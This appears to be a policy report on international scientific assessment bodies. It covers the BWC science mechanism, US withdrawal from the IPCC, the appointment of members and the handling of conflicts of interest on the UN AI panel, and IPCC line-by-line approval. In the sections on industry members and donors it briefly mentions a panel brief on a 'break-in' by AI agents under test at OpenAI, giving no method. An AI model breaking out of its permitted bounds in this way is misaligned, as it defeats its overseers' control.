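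The 2022 review conference decided to develop a mechanism "with a view to establishing" it, but left the design open and asked a working group for recommendations, according to the text quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). Those talks produced the hybrid, in which all states would sit in a Review Group and a smaller Reporting Committee of experts would do the detailed work. It had considerable support by December 2024, according to CBW Events' *Discussion of the S&T mechanism and ongoing bilateral consultations* (2024), although some delegations worried that countries with no experts to nominate would go unheard. The Review Group would at least give those countries a place to speak.

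The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, tried out the idea. The organisers chose a broad topic, the use of AI in the life sciences, and an open-ended group narrowed it down for a limited-size body (IAP 2024). The exercise shows that the two bodies can divide the work. But participants came by invitation, and the organisers gave priority to scientific credentials, so the exercise could not show how the open group would behave if governments chose who attended.

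By August 2026 negotiators had agreed on much of the design. The committee would have up to 25 members, who would act as individuals. If one left early, the member states would meet informally to choose a replacement. Some delegations had wanted the expert's own government to name the successor, but others thought this would make the experts look like government representatives. Negotiators had not agreed on the wording about geography and gender. Many delegations wanted the selection to reflect both, and only the United States refused. When the chair asked whether it could join the consensus, the American delegate replied, "regrettably, we cannot", according to a United Nations transcript.

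The harder question is how much control governments will have over the experts' work. The Review Group would report to member states every year, but the chair had set aside the question of which of the new bodies' decisions would need consensus. If the Review Group needed consensus to forward the committee's findings, a single government could delay them, and the committee's independence would matter much less.

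By the secretariat's count, negotiators had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the working group's draft report, which also covers verification and other subjects. But all of this agreement is provisional until governments accept the whole document, and on the first day of the August session some delegations publicly rejected wording they had accepted in private. The science mechanism is also tied politically to a second mechanism, for international cooperation and assistance, and neither is likely to pass alone. Iran and Russia have raised most of the recent objections to the draft as a whole.

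The final session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, Tenth Session* (2026). The next review conference follows in 2027. A few individual delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better. In a personal comment for CBW Events, Guthrie says the obvious choice is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

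### When a major state leaves

The United States has ordered its withdrawal from two assessment bodies, the IPCC and IPBES. President Trump's memorandum of 7 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists them among 66 organisations. It also lists the UN climate convention, whose negotiators are the main users of IPCC reports. It does not list UNSCEAR, the IAEA, the UN's AI panel, or the IPCC's two founders, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme.

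The legal effect of leaving the IPCC is unclear, because under the IPCC's own definition the United States remains a member for as long as it belongs to the UN or the World Meteorological Organization. It can stop attending and paying, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) says that agencies must do both. The American seat is therefore empty, and no other country can take it. In UNSCEAR, by contrast, the General Assembly could give a departing member's place to another state.

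A country that is absent cannot object to a decision. The United States still takes part in the biological weapons talks, where its refusal alone was enough to keep the wording on geography and gender unsettled. It has given up that power in the IPCC, but its absence has not made agreement easy for the other countries, which have continued to argue over the timetable of the seventh assessment since the memorandum.

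The memorandum gives no figures for the money involved. The IPCC Trust Fund, which helps delegates from poor countries travel to meetings, depends on voluntary contributions, so a large donor's departure threatens that support. The developed country that supplies a working group's co-chair also normally pays for the staff who support the group's authors. This arrangement became a problem well before the memorandum. In February 2025 the US government kept its delegates away from the IPCC plenary in Hangzhou, and NASA ended a contract for staff supporting the working group on cutting emissions. NASA's chief scientist, Katherine Calvin, was one of that group's co-chairs.

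The withdrawal threatens authorship less, because the IPCC appoints authors as individuals. Before the withdrawal, 55 authors of the seventh assessment's three main reports came from the United States, second only to the UK's 59, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*. The memorandum does not remove them from their chapters, and observer organisations such as scientific societies can nominate American authors without the government's help. But the work is unpaid and takes years. University scientists may be able to find travel money elsewhere, while those at federal agencies work for institutions that the president has told to stop participating.

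## How are the scientists chosen, and how are their conflicts of interest handled?

Governments cannot vote on what the UN's AI panel publishes, so they influence it most when they appoint its 40 members. If an IPCC author has a stake in the findings, co-authors, outside reviewers and a plenary of governments still check the text. Members of the AI panel face fewer checks, and many AI specialists work for companies that could gain or lose a great deal from what the panel writes. The choice of members and the rules on what they must declare therefore matter more for the AI panel than for the IPCC.

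### From two committees to one panel

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations and circulated a first text, the zero draft, on 19 March 2025. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a summary from a civil society project on digital policy, describes a panel with two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts without a vote by governments, and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers. The experts would decide what to study, set up working groups, choose the groups' chairs from among themselves and oversee everything the panel published. The advisers would contribute to that work.

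In its response to the draft, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC 2025) welcomed a body small enough to keep up with the technology and approved of members serving in a personal capacity. Civil society groups were less satisfied. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) objected that the relationship between the two committees was unclear. It asked for safeguards against capture by companies and domination by states, and for members to keep disclosing their interests after their appointment.

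The next draft, of 15 May, merged the committees into one panel of 40. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 people would choose the panel's members. The Secretary-General would appoint half of this committee. A new "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly would elect the other half from governments' nominees and discuss the panel's work twice a year.

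Both ideas disappeared within three weeks. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes the replacement, in which the Secretary-General would invite applications and recommend a closed list of 40 names to the Assembly. Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights organisation, had considered the appointment committee an important improvement, and it called the new draft "a clear regression".

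Governments would have had to elect half of the committee before it could choose anyone, and they might have moved their quarrels about the panel into that election. But the panel still has no group outside the UN's own offices whose job is to examine candidates. The committee would have filled that role, and it could also have read the candidates' declarations of interest.

The later drafts kept the Secretary-General's list but changed the limits on it. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* gives the dates.

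| Version | Members | How they are chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March 2025 | 20 experts and 40 advisers | The Secretary-General appoints the experts; the Assembly elects the advisers |
| First revision, 15 May | 40 | A committee of 20 appoints them |
| Second revision, 4 June | 40 | The Secretary-General recommends a closed list; the Assembly appoints |
| Third revision, 24 June | 40 | The same, with at most two members per nationality and no UN employees |
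| Fourth revision, 17 July | 40 | The same, but with the limit of two applied to affiliation instead of nationality |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | 40 | The same, with at most two members per nationality or affiliation |

Under the June drafts, the Secretary-General was to give "due consideration" to governments' own nominees. The July draft left these nominees out, and the resolution restored them. Restoring them looks like a concession to the developing countries, which, according to Oweke, had wanted more say over nominations.

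The UN General Assembly draft of 4 June only encouraged candidates to disclose "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". The 24 June draft required disclosure but referred only to "all conflicts of interest", and the resolution kept that wording.

Making disclosure compulsory was a clear improvement, but dropping the three adjectives may have undone part of it. The resolution still mentions financial, professional and personal interests that "may affect" impartiality, which covers most potential conflicts. But a candidate's laboratory might receive a grant from a foundation that also invests in AI companies. The candidate may sincerely believe that the grant affects nothing and leave it out, although many readers of the panel's reports would want to know about it. If the resolution had kept the word "perceived", the candidate would have had to disclose the grant.

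The UN General Assembly resolution also doesn't specify who reads the declarations, whether anyone outside the UN may see them, or what happens when a member has a conflict. It does require candidates to submit them with their nominations and members to keep them up to date. The resolution is stricter about donations to the panel, which donors are to make on the understanding that they will become public.

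### Forty people out of 2,600

The UN accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Its *Open Call for Candidates* invited specialists in fields from machine learning and robotics to ethics and international law. Applicants submitted a form and a CV of up to three pages, both in English. The position is unpaid, so members need a salary from another job, and most conflicts of interest arise from such outside work.

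More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, so fewer than one in 65 got a seat. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres describes an "independent review" of the candidates by three UN organisations: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

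The same three organisations now help to run the panel's secretariat. The digital office coordinates it under Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, and the ITU and UNESCO supply staff. Oweke reports that governments had wanted to avoid putting that office in charge because UN agencies compete for mandates and donors' money. The resolution bars UN employees from sitting on the panel, but not from screening the candidates and then working for those chosen. The UN states that the secretariat has no say over the panel's scientific work, which limits the harm, but an appointment committee would have kept the screening separate from the secretariat.

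Gill and Guterres told journalists on 4 February 2026 that the 40 names would go to the General Assembly. Gill said expertise had come first, but geography and gender had also counted (UN News, 2026). The list had 19 women and 21 men.

The geographical balance depends on whether one counts by country or by region. The UN's *Panel Members* lists people from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. By the UN's five regional groups, the Western group (which includes Australia, Israel and Türkiye as well as North America and Western Europe) has 15 seats, Asia and the Pacific 10, Africa 8, Latin America and the Caribbean 4, and Eastern Europe 3. The Western group therefore holds more than a third of the seats, though it contains only about 15 per cent of the UN's member states.

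Nationality is also a poor guide to where people work. Eight members hold posts at American universities, but the UN lists only two members under the United States. The other six come from Iran, Italy, Latvia, the Philippines, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal. Four of the eight African members are professors in Europe or North America. A Senegalese scientist at Princeton may know a lot about West Africa's needs, and the panel would lose some of its best people if it excluded everyone who has emigrated. But a government that wants members who have built AI systems with local data and unreliable electricity can't assume that people have this experience because of their nationality.

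The limit on affiliations partly corrects for this by allowing each institution at most two members, a number that Princeton and ETH Zurich have both reached. It does not prevent members from being concentrated in one country's universities.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025. Six months later, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the members, and the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

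The American delegate criticised none of the 40 people. According to the UN summary of the meeting, she called the panel and the related Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting on AI governance, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone a technology that will determine economic and strategic competition. If the complaint is about regulation, it applies poorly to the panel, which reviews research and cannot set rules. It applies better to the Dialogue, where governments discuss how to govern AI. The United States disputed the UN's right to do the work at all, so a different list of names would not have met its objection.

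Ukraine, by contrast, supported the panel and joined a European Union statement welcoming it, but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. The Ukrainian delegate said that this person's close links with Russian institutions and role in managing a leading state-owned bank raised concerns about a potential conflict of interest. The panel's only Russian member is Andrei Neznamov. The UN describes him as chair of Russia's national commission on AI ethics and managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank, which is a more limited job than running the bank.

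Ukraine's abstention shows a weakness in the procedure. The Secretary-General nominated 40 people for 40 seats, and the Assembly voted once on all of them. A government that objected to one person could reject all 40 or drop the objection. Mexico's delegate defended the list and regretted that anyone had requested a vote on it "as a whole".

If governments voted on each name, they could remove a candidate with a serious conflict of interest, but they could also remove one whose research they dislike, and rival governments would probably start vetoing each other's candidates. It would be better for somebody independent to examine a complaint like Ukraine's before the list is final, and to publish the result. At present, nobody outside the process can tell whether the UN considered Neznamov's position and found it acceptable.

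It would also be hard to write a rule that excluded people with links to a state without excluding many others. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Such members can serve in a personal capacity and still have connections with their governments.

Most other speakers supported the list. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the bloc of developing countries, recognised the Secretary-General's efforts on geographical balance and regretted that a vote had taken place (G77, *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, 2026). China urged the panel to treat help for countries with less AI capacity as a core issue, and Iran asked it to listen to developing countries. Newsday reported that America's European allies voted in favour.

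The United Kingdom's delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

### How other bodies appoint their experts

In the IPCC, governments, observer organisations and bureau members nominate authors, and the bureau of each working group selects them. A bureau may also choose people who were not nominated but are known for their publications. It has to aim for a range of scientific views, regions and experience, and for a balance of men and women. Governments do not vote on authors, but they do vote on bureau members. Each government may nominate candidates, and the plenary elects them by secret ballot to seats it has divided among six world regions.

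As a result, politics affects the choice of a few dozen officers much more than the choice of several hundred authors. The AI panel cannot separate the two in the same way, because its 40 members both write its reports and elect its officers.

IPBES, the biodiversity platform, has a stricter regional rule. Its plenary elects a Multidisciplinary Expert Panel of 25 people from government nominees, five from each of the UN's regional groups. Members serve in a personal capacity, oversee the scientific work and select assessment authors. At most a fifth of those authors may be nominees of organisations other than governments. If the UN's AI panel used equal regional shares, each group would have eight seats, which is seven fewer than now for the Western group and five more for Eastern Europe. That would please governments that judge a panel by its regional balance, but the AI panel would probably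 lose more expertise than IPBES does, because AI expertise is spread less evenly than knowledge of ecosystems.

The UN's Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War gives governments less control over appointments than either. The General Assembly created it in December 2024, with France, Russia and the United Kingdom voting against, and it is due to report in 2027. The Secretary-General appointed its 21 members in July 2025 without a vote on their names, so a nuclear-armed state that feared the panel's findings had no chance to contest a candidate the way Ukraine did for the AI panel. This method depends on confidence in one official. Where governments have that confidence, it seems the best way to staff a panel on a subject that the most powerful states would prefer not to have examined.

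### Members who work for technology companies

Oweke counts four people on the 40-member AI panel whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Judging by the UN's list, they appear to be Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. Governments disagreed about the panel's independence from states, but almost all wanted it to be independent of these companies. Oweke doubts that it can be, and notes that some of them have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research.

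A count of four leaves out many commercial interests. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company, and is its chief scientist. Awa Bousso Dramé runs the company CoastGIS. Several university professors on the panel have founded or co-founded firms. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business and now directs a research laboratory. These interests differ greatly in size and relevance, and the short biographies on the UN's website don't show who owns shares, who receives consulting fees or whose laboratory depends on a company's grants.

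A company salary gives a member a real interest, though it doesn't show that the member's judgement is biased. Tadesse, for instance, leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya that works with governments and charities. The interest can bear on a specific report, such as the panel's September 2026 brief on the break-in by AI agents under test at OpenAI. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, while Google and Meta compete with it, so an employee of any of the three would have had a reason to want that brief to be milder or harsher.

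The usual remedy is recusal, which means that a member with a stake in a subject steps aside from work on it. This suits a brief on a single company, but it suits the annual report much less well, because a report on the whole of AI concerns the business of every large developer on most of its pages. A member who recused from everything relevant to Google, for example, would be excluded from most of the work.

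Interests can also arise from public roles. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines the roles of the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio. He chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the EU's scientific panel for its AI Act. In April 2025, the British government gave notice that it would award £720,000, without competition, to Mila, the research institute he founded, to employ staff for the report. Bengio also advises the Alignment Project, a British programme that funds AI safety research. The programme granted up to £697,756 to a project he leads at LawZero, a non-profit he also founded.

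Kahl alleges no wrongdoing. The government said the programme's advisory board has no part in choosing which projects receive money, and the grant went to the organisation. Kahl objects that each institution checks its own decision and that none has shown it considered how the roles affect one another. When asked in the House of Lords what interests the advisers had declared, the government did not answer that part of the question.

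### Donors and the dispute over independence

The UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel within existing resources and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute. The panel therefore needs donors. Its preliminary report of July 2026 lists them as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from a fortune made in technology.

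In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that readers learn very little from these names. The panel's report gave no amounts or conditions, did not separate money from support in kind, and contained no declarations of the members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this was evidence of capture. They objected that the panel was asking the public to trust its members as scientists, when climate scientists had found that they had to earn such trust by being open.

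The missing amounts matter because a donor's influence depends on how much it gives. A government that lends a meeting room for three days has little hold over the panel, but a donor that pays for most of the research staff could change the panel's work by hinting that it might stop paying. Naming both in the same sentence makes them look equal. A list of names also probably does not satisfy the resolution, which calls for "voluntary contributions that are made public". This most naturally means that the public should learn what each donor gave.

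Tucker and colleagues questioned why the report gave so much space to the most advanced AI systems and to catastrophic risk, and less to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They noted that this emphasis matched the research of some of the panel's most prominent members.

A scientist who has studied catastrophic risk for years will tend to find it important without gaining anything from saying so, which is a different problem from a conflict of interest. Under the IPCC's policy, a strongly held view is a bias, which the organisers should balance by choosing colleagues with other views, and a conflict of interest exists only when someone stands to benefit. The remedy for the panel's emphasis on advanced systems would therefore be a balanced writing team and, as Tucker and colleagues recommend, a published account of how the panel ranks topics. The incident at OpenAI suggests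 that the emphasis was reasonable, but the panel should still give its reasons.

Four days after the panel announced its brief on that incident, the British newspaper Byline Times published an investigation titled *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026). Ahmed reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

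An acknowledgement of this kind is less damaging than it sounds, because a person can have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong. Ties through a common donor are also weaker than a salary, since the donor may never mention the company to the scientist. It matters more whether the UN knew about the ties and acted on them. Kahl writes that the UN assessed declarations from candidates before nominating them, and agreed on measures such as recusal where it found them necessary. Kahl presents this as an example of good practice.

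Kahl and Tucker's group can both be right, because the UN may have examined every declaration carefully and still have published none of them. If so, a journalist can discover a tie that the UN has known about for months and appear to have exposed it. The InterAcademy Partnership, the network of science academies, warns its own study panels in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that allegations of bias or conflict can undermine a report however competent its panel was.

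### Who should see the declarations?

Tucker and colleagues compare how three established organisations handle conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU, publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

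People may declare more when their declarations are confidential, because their neighbours and employers will not read them, and a committee can ask follow-up questions that would be embarrassing in public. But confidentiality works only if outsiders trust the committee. In the IPCC, the plenary of governments adopted the conflict policy and the committee applies it. The AI panel writes its own rules, so its members decide how to handle their own conflicts of interest, and if declarations were confidential, nobody outside the UN could check the result.

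The IPCC took more than 20 years to adopt a conflict-of-interest policy. It did so in 2011, and only after an outside review by science academies had pointed out that it had none. By comparison, the AI panel was less than five months old when Tucker and colleagues criticised it.

Publishing declarations lets journalists, governments and rival scientists find conflicts of interest that a committee missed. It can also expose members to harassment and deter candidates who value their privacy. The AI panel should still have enough candidates, since more than 2,600 people applied for its 40 unpaid seats. It could protect members by leaving home addresses and exact sums out of the published declarations, which would still name their employers, their funders and the companies in which they hold shares.

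Disclosure before each meeting can catch conflicts of interest that a yearly form would miss. When members joined in February 2026, they could not have known that the panel would examine an incident at OpenAI that summer. A fresh declaration at the start of each thematic brief would reveal interests that had seemed irrelevant before. The panel could easily combine these declarations with a public register.

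Tucker and colleagues recommend the fullest form of public disclosure. They also want a standing committee with rules on recusal, an account of every donor's contribution and its conditions, a common fund so that no government's money pays for a particular report, and a firewall between the panel's scientists and its secretariat. The committee is the most important of these because, even when a register shows that a member owns shares in a company, somebody has to decide whether that member may draft the paragraph about it.

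Useful disclosure can be brief, as the critique shows. A note at the end says that Virginia Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Another says that Tech Policy Press, which published the piece, has received money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund supports the panel. Readers can consider both facts in a few seconds, and neither makes the arguments worse.

### What would a panel lose by excluding industry staff?

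The EU excludes people with conflicts of interest from the scientific panel that helps enforce its AI Act. The European Commission (2025) required candidates to show that they were independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, both when they applied and throughout their term. The four employees of American technology companies could not have joined under this rule.

The argument against such a rule is that some knowledge exists only inside the companies. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* holds that even the EU's panel needs experts with "deep, hands-on knowledge" of the leading developers' work. Someone who has trained a very large model knows which published test results are easy to inflate, which safety measures engineers skip near a deadline, and which problems the field has quietly given up on. A professor with a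 small computing budget may not learn these things until years later.

Inside knowledge is a good reason to admit company staff, but a weaker one than it seems. The UN panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, and employees usually can't reveal their companies' secrets. They therefore mostly add judgement about published work, which is valuable, but people who recently left a company can supply much of it. The panel's current membership also fits this argument badly. No member's entry on the UN's list mentions a job at OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the developers whose systems the panel most needs to understand.

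Excluding people with conflicts of interest has limits too. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, a submission by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academic research to gain indirect influence, and concludes that the EU cannot hope to "actively manage" conflicts on its panel. If that is true, a ban on company employees will miss much of the problem, because it still admits researchers with industry grants. A rule strict enough to exclude every researcher with industry funding might leave too few experts to fill a panel.

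Companies also influence a panel through the evidence it uses. The UN panel warned in its preliminary report that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own products. Tucker and colleagues point out that the same report relied heavily on developers' test scores and related forecasts to describe what AI can do. Forty professors with no industry ties would have had to use much of the same material, because often nothing else is available, but they would have had less reason to judge it leniently.

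How strict a panel's conflict-of-interest rule should be depends on the consequences of its advice. The EU's panel advises on which models pose systemic risks, and that advice can lead to legal duties for a particular company. The company can challenge those duties in court, and the Irish council expects such challenges to succeed if the panel is not objectively impartial. Excluding company employees from that panel is therefore worth the loss of inside knowledge. The UN panel's findings are not binding, so it can include a few company employees, provided that it publishes their interests and keeps them away from text about their employers and close competitors. It would be prudent to keep them from serving as co-chairs or lead authors as well. There seems to be no study comparing the accuracy of panels with and without industry members, so this judgement is more about trust in the panels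 than about their accuracy.

A panel that excluded company staff could still ask for their help. The UN General Assembly allows the AI panel to "consult informally with external experts", so an engineer from OpenAI could explain a test result without holding a seat. But only candidates and members have to disclose their interests. An outside expert could advise on a chapter without declaring anything, and readers might never learn of the conversation. Moving company staff into this informal role could make their influence harder to see, unless the panel extended its disclosure rules to everyone it consults. Those rules would also need to cover shares, because an engineer who has left an AI company may still own a stake worth far more than their old salary.

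## How do governments approve a report line by line?

In the IPCC, governments decide the final content of the summary for policymakers, the part of a report that most people read. Their delegates meet the authors for about five days and go through the summary sentence by sentence, usually finishing with an all-night session.

### Approval, adoption and acceptance

A report by an IPCC working group has more than 1,000 pages, too many for delegates to debate. The IPCC's procedures therefore define three levels of endorsement, which differ in how closely governments examine the text.

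| Level | What it applies to | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Summaries for policymakers | Discuss and agree on every line |
| Adoption | The longer part of the synthesis report | Agree on one section at a time, roughly a page or less |
| Acceptance | The full report of a working group | Endorse it as a whole, without discussing each line |

The synthesis report combines the findings of an entire assessment cycle. It has its own summary for policymakers, which also needs line-by-line approval.

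Acceptance means that governments consider a report comprehensive, objective and balanced. The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters, and the cover must state that the working group accepted the report but did not approve it in detail. A government can therefore accept a report and later dispute a paragraph in it without contradicting itself.

Governments approve the summary in the working group, whose sessions are open to all member governments. The full panel must then accept the summary but cannot change it, although it can note substantial disagreements. This prevents a government that lost an argument in the working group from reopening it in the panel.

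After governments accept the chapters, the authors can still change them to match the summary, even though the summary is supposed to follow the chapters. Apart from minor editing, the IPCC allows only changes needed for consistency, which the authors must list in writing. Many are probably harmless, such as replacing a term that delegates found confusing. But because the chapters can be changed to match the summary, the summary must be accurate when the session ends. On this point, the procedures state only that the authors in charge of the chapters "should be consulted".

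### What happens in the room

The authors have more power in practice than that wording suggests. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes how the sessions work, using interviews, meeting records, governments' written comments and direct observation.

The IPCC developed the procedure by trial and error. At one early session, John Houghton, who co-chaired the working group on physical science, brought a 40-page summary, and delegates contested every line and sometimes every word. The IPCC eventually published that text as a technical summary and used a shorter one for policymakers. The 1990 plenary on the first assessment's overall findings ended at four in the morning, a day late, with delegates crowding onto the podium and shouting at each other. The IPCC wrote line-by-line approval into its rules in 1993.

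Governments comment in writing on a draft of the summary, and the authors then have about two weeks to revise it, finishing at the venue. Delegates often receive the new version only a day, or even an hour, before the session. The chairs time the release carefully, because an early one gives governments time to prepare firm objections, while a late one provokes complaints that can make the whole week's negotiations more tense.

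Some governments arrive with comments from several ministries and a list of sentences they want to change, while others have barely read the draft. In an IPCC survey, six of the 19 developing and former communist countries that replied had not carried out a government review of any report from the third or fourth assessment. Hughes thinks the true share is probably higher because so few countries replied.

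The session itself follows a routine:

1. The draft appears on a large screen, with the passage under discussion in yellow. The authors of that passage join the chairs on the podium, explain what they have changed since the last draft and point to the evidence in the chapters.
2. Delegates ask questions, object or propose new wording. Most of the discussion is about what a term means and how to put it in language that policymakers will understand. The chair keeps pressing for specific proposals.
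3. The authors say whether a proposal fits the chapter and the research behind it. If it does and nobody objects, the chair gavels the passage through and moves to the next.
4. If the disagreement persists, the chair sends it to a contact group, which usually has one chair from a developed and one from a developing country. Smaller disputes go to a "huddle", an informal conversation at the side of the hall or in a corridor. There the authors and the governments concerned try to write a sentence that everyone can accept. Authors may leave the room to confer or contact colleagues who worked on the chapter. Delegates may send a photograph of the wording to their capital or phone a minister.
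5. The new text goes back to the plenary, where any government can still object to it.
6. When delegates have approved the last line, the working group accepts the full report, and the panel then accepts both.

The first few sentences can take a whole morning, because commenting on an introduction requires no technical knowledge and nearly every delegation has an opinion on it. Delegates are often still discussing the opening paragraphs at the end of the second day. Experienced chairs listen patiently at first to earn the delegates' trust, then push harder once everyone can see that time is running out. But a government that wants to remove a passage can also use the deadline, by objecting until the others would rather drop the passage than lose the whole summary.

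Authors can reject a sentence that the evidence does not support, but they cannot make governments keep a sentence that it does support. As a result, when authors lose an argument, the summary usually omits the point or states it vaguely, and outright errors should be rare. Readers can trust what an approved summary says much more than any inference from what it leaves out.

A government can also gain power by staying away from the smaller groups. At the 1995 session in Madrid on the physical science report, the Saudi delegation missed a discussion in which other delegates and the authors agreed on wording, then objected to it in plenary. Ben Santer, the lead author, lost his temper and replied that the Saudis could have raised their points in the group. The head of their delegation, Mohammad Al Sabban, told Santer that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have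 an independent opinion". Delegations of one or two people often can't attend every group, so the chair cannot simply rule that absent governments have lost the right to object.

Under IPCC rules since 1991, delegates must try their best to reach consensus, but if they can't, they explain their differing views and can ask the IPCC to record them. One government's objection therefore doesn't have to block a sentence. In Madrid, Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote. But this threat works only on governments that mind being seen to object alone.

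### The figures that governments deleted in 2014

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the fifth assessment's summary on cutting emissions. The draft included figures that showed how much countries in each income group emitted.

Grouping countries by income was highly contentious because the 1997 Kyoto Protocol had required emission cuts only from developed countries, and governments were then negotiating the agreement they would adopt in Paris in 2015. If the IPCC used income groups, it would be easier to argue that fast-growing economies such as China should take on commitments too.

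Governments had already stated their positions in written comments. One objected to the statement that developed countries bore much of the causal responsibility for climate change, because developing countries had produced 48 per cent of cumulative emissions between 1850 and 2010. China complained that the draft emphasised the decade from 2000 to 2010 and neglected long-term trends and emissions per person. The IPCC removed most governments' names before publishing the comments, so Hughes sorted the comments into developed and developing camps by comparing them with positions governments had taken at other meetings.

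Both complaints had some merit. A chart of total emissions since 2000 and a chart of emissions per person since 1850 can both be accurate and still make different countries look most responsible. A good summary might have shown both and explained the difference.

A contact group worked on the problem for three days without solving it. The governments that opposed using income groups said they were worried that policymakers would use the summary in the climate negotiations. The plenary deleted four figures, all the related paragraphs, and the references to the relevant parts of the full report.

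The authors published the deleted figures in *Science*. Robert Stavins, who had drafted a section on international cooperation that also lost much of its content, complained to the bureau in a letter, which he later posted on a blog with the missing text. Hughes considers these actions largely symbolic, since governments had already kept the material out of the document that negotiators would cite. These actions did at least make the deletions public. The IPCC also publishes its drafts and the review comments once a report is final, so a patient reader can see what was cut, though very few policymakers will look.

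### Does approval make the text more cautious?

A 2016 paper in *Science Advances* by Mach and colleagues, which studied revisions across drafts, found that summaries in the fourth and fifth assessments grew by 17 to 53 per cent, as cited by Hughes. The sixth assessment's summary on cutting emissions grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval, making it the longest the IPCC had produced.

Hughes suspects that some governments wanted that summary to be long so that fewer people would absorb it. This is possible, but a summary would also grow if 30 governments each asked for one more finding that mattered to them, so we can't tell from page counts which explanation is right.

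Most interventions change the wording or the order of sentences. Some make the science easier to understand, while others make it less clear. During the same approval, Saudi Arabia intervened at least seven times to add the word "unabated" to statements about emissions. In climate diplomacy, unabated fossil fuels are those burned without capturing most of the carbon dioxide, so the added word leaves room to keep burning them with capture equipment. Each insertion is small and hard to call false, but together they change which uses of fossil fuels readers think have to end.

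Attempts to weaken a finding often fail. In 2007, China and Saudi Arabia tried to soften the conclusion that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, but the published summary kept the phrase. But at that year's session on climate impacts, their objections reportedly lowered the certainty assigned to one statement, and an author walked out, though accounts of the incident differ.

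By contrast, Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago often supported the authors during the sixth assessment's three working group approvals, and spoke about the 1.5°C limit, losses and urgency. They appear 165 times in the published records, about 6 per cent of all recorded interventions. Three of Saint Kitts and Nevis's four delegates at the approval of the synthesis report came from the research institute Climate Analytics. De Pryck, who observed approval sessions, found that delegations coordinate through the blocs they use in climate negotiations, which allows small island states to follow several groups at once.

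These efforts matter because a few participants make most of the recorded interventions. The European Union and its members made 24 per cent, India 15 per cent, Saudi Arabia 11 per cent and the United States 9 per cent. Delegation size explains little of this. Japan has sent the largest delegations on average to approvals of the synthesis report, but it spoke far less than India in the working group sessions. The counts are seriously incomplete, however, because the observers who compile the records do not name countries in contact groups and huddles, where governments often settle the most contested sentences.

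There is good evidence that approval lengthens summaries, makes some disputed passages vaguer and occasionally removes findings. It is plausible, but less well supported, that approval makes summaries systematically too cautious. Testing this would require classifying every change by whether it made the danger seem larger or smaller, and comparing each with the underlying chapter. Researchers who observe a few sessions can learn how a finding gets weakened, but not how often this happens.

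### Do governments stand by what they have approved?

According to a 2024 IPCC factsheet, line-by-line discussion makes statements as "direct, clear and unambiguous as possible". The deletions and the added "unabated" are hard to reconcile with that. The IPCC's other argument, that endorsement adds to a report's authority, is more convincing. A government that could have challenged every sentence will find it awkward to say later that scientists imposed the text on it.

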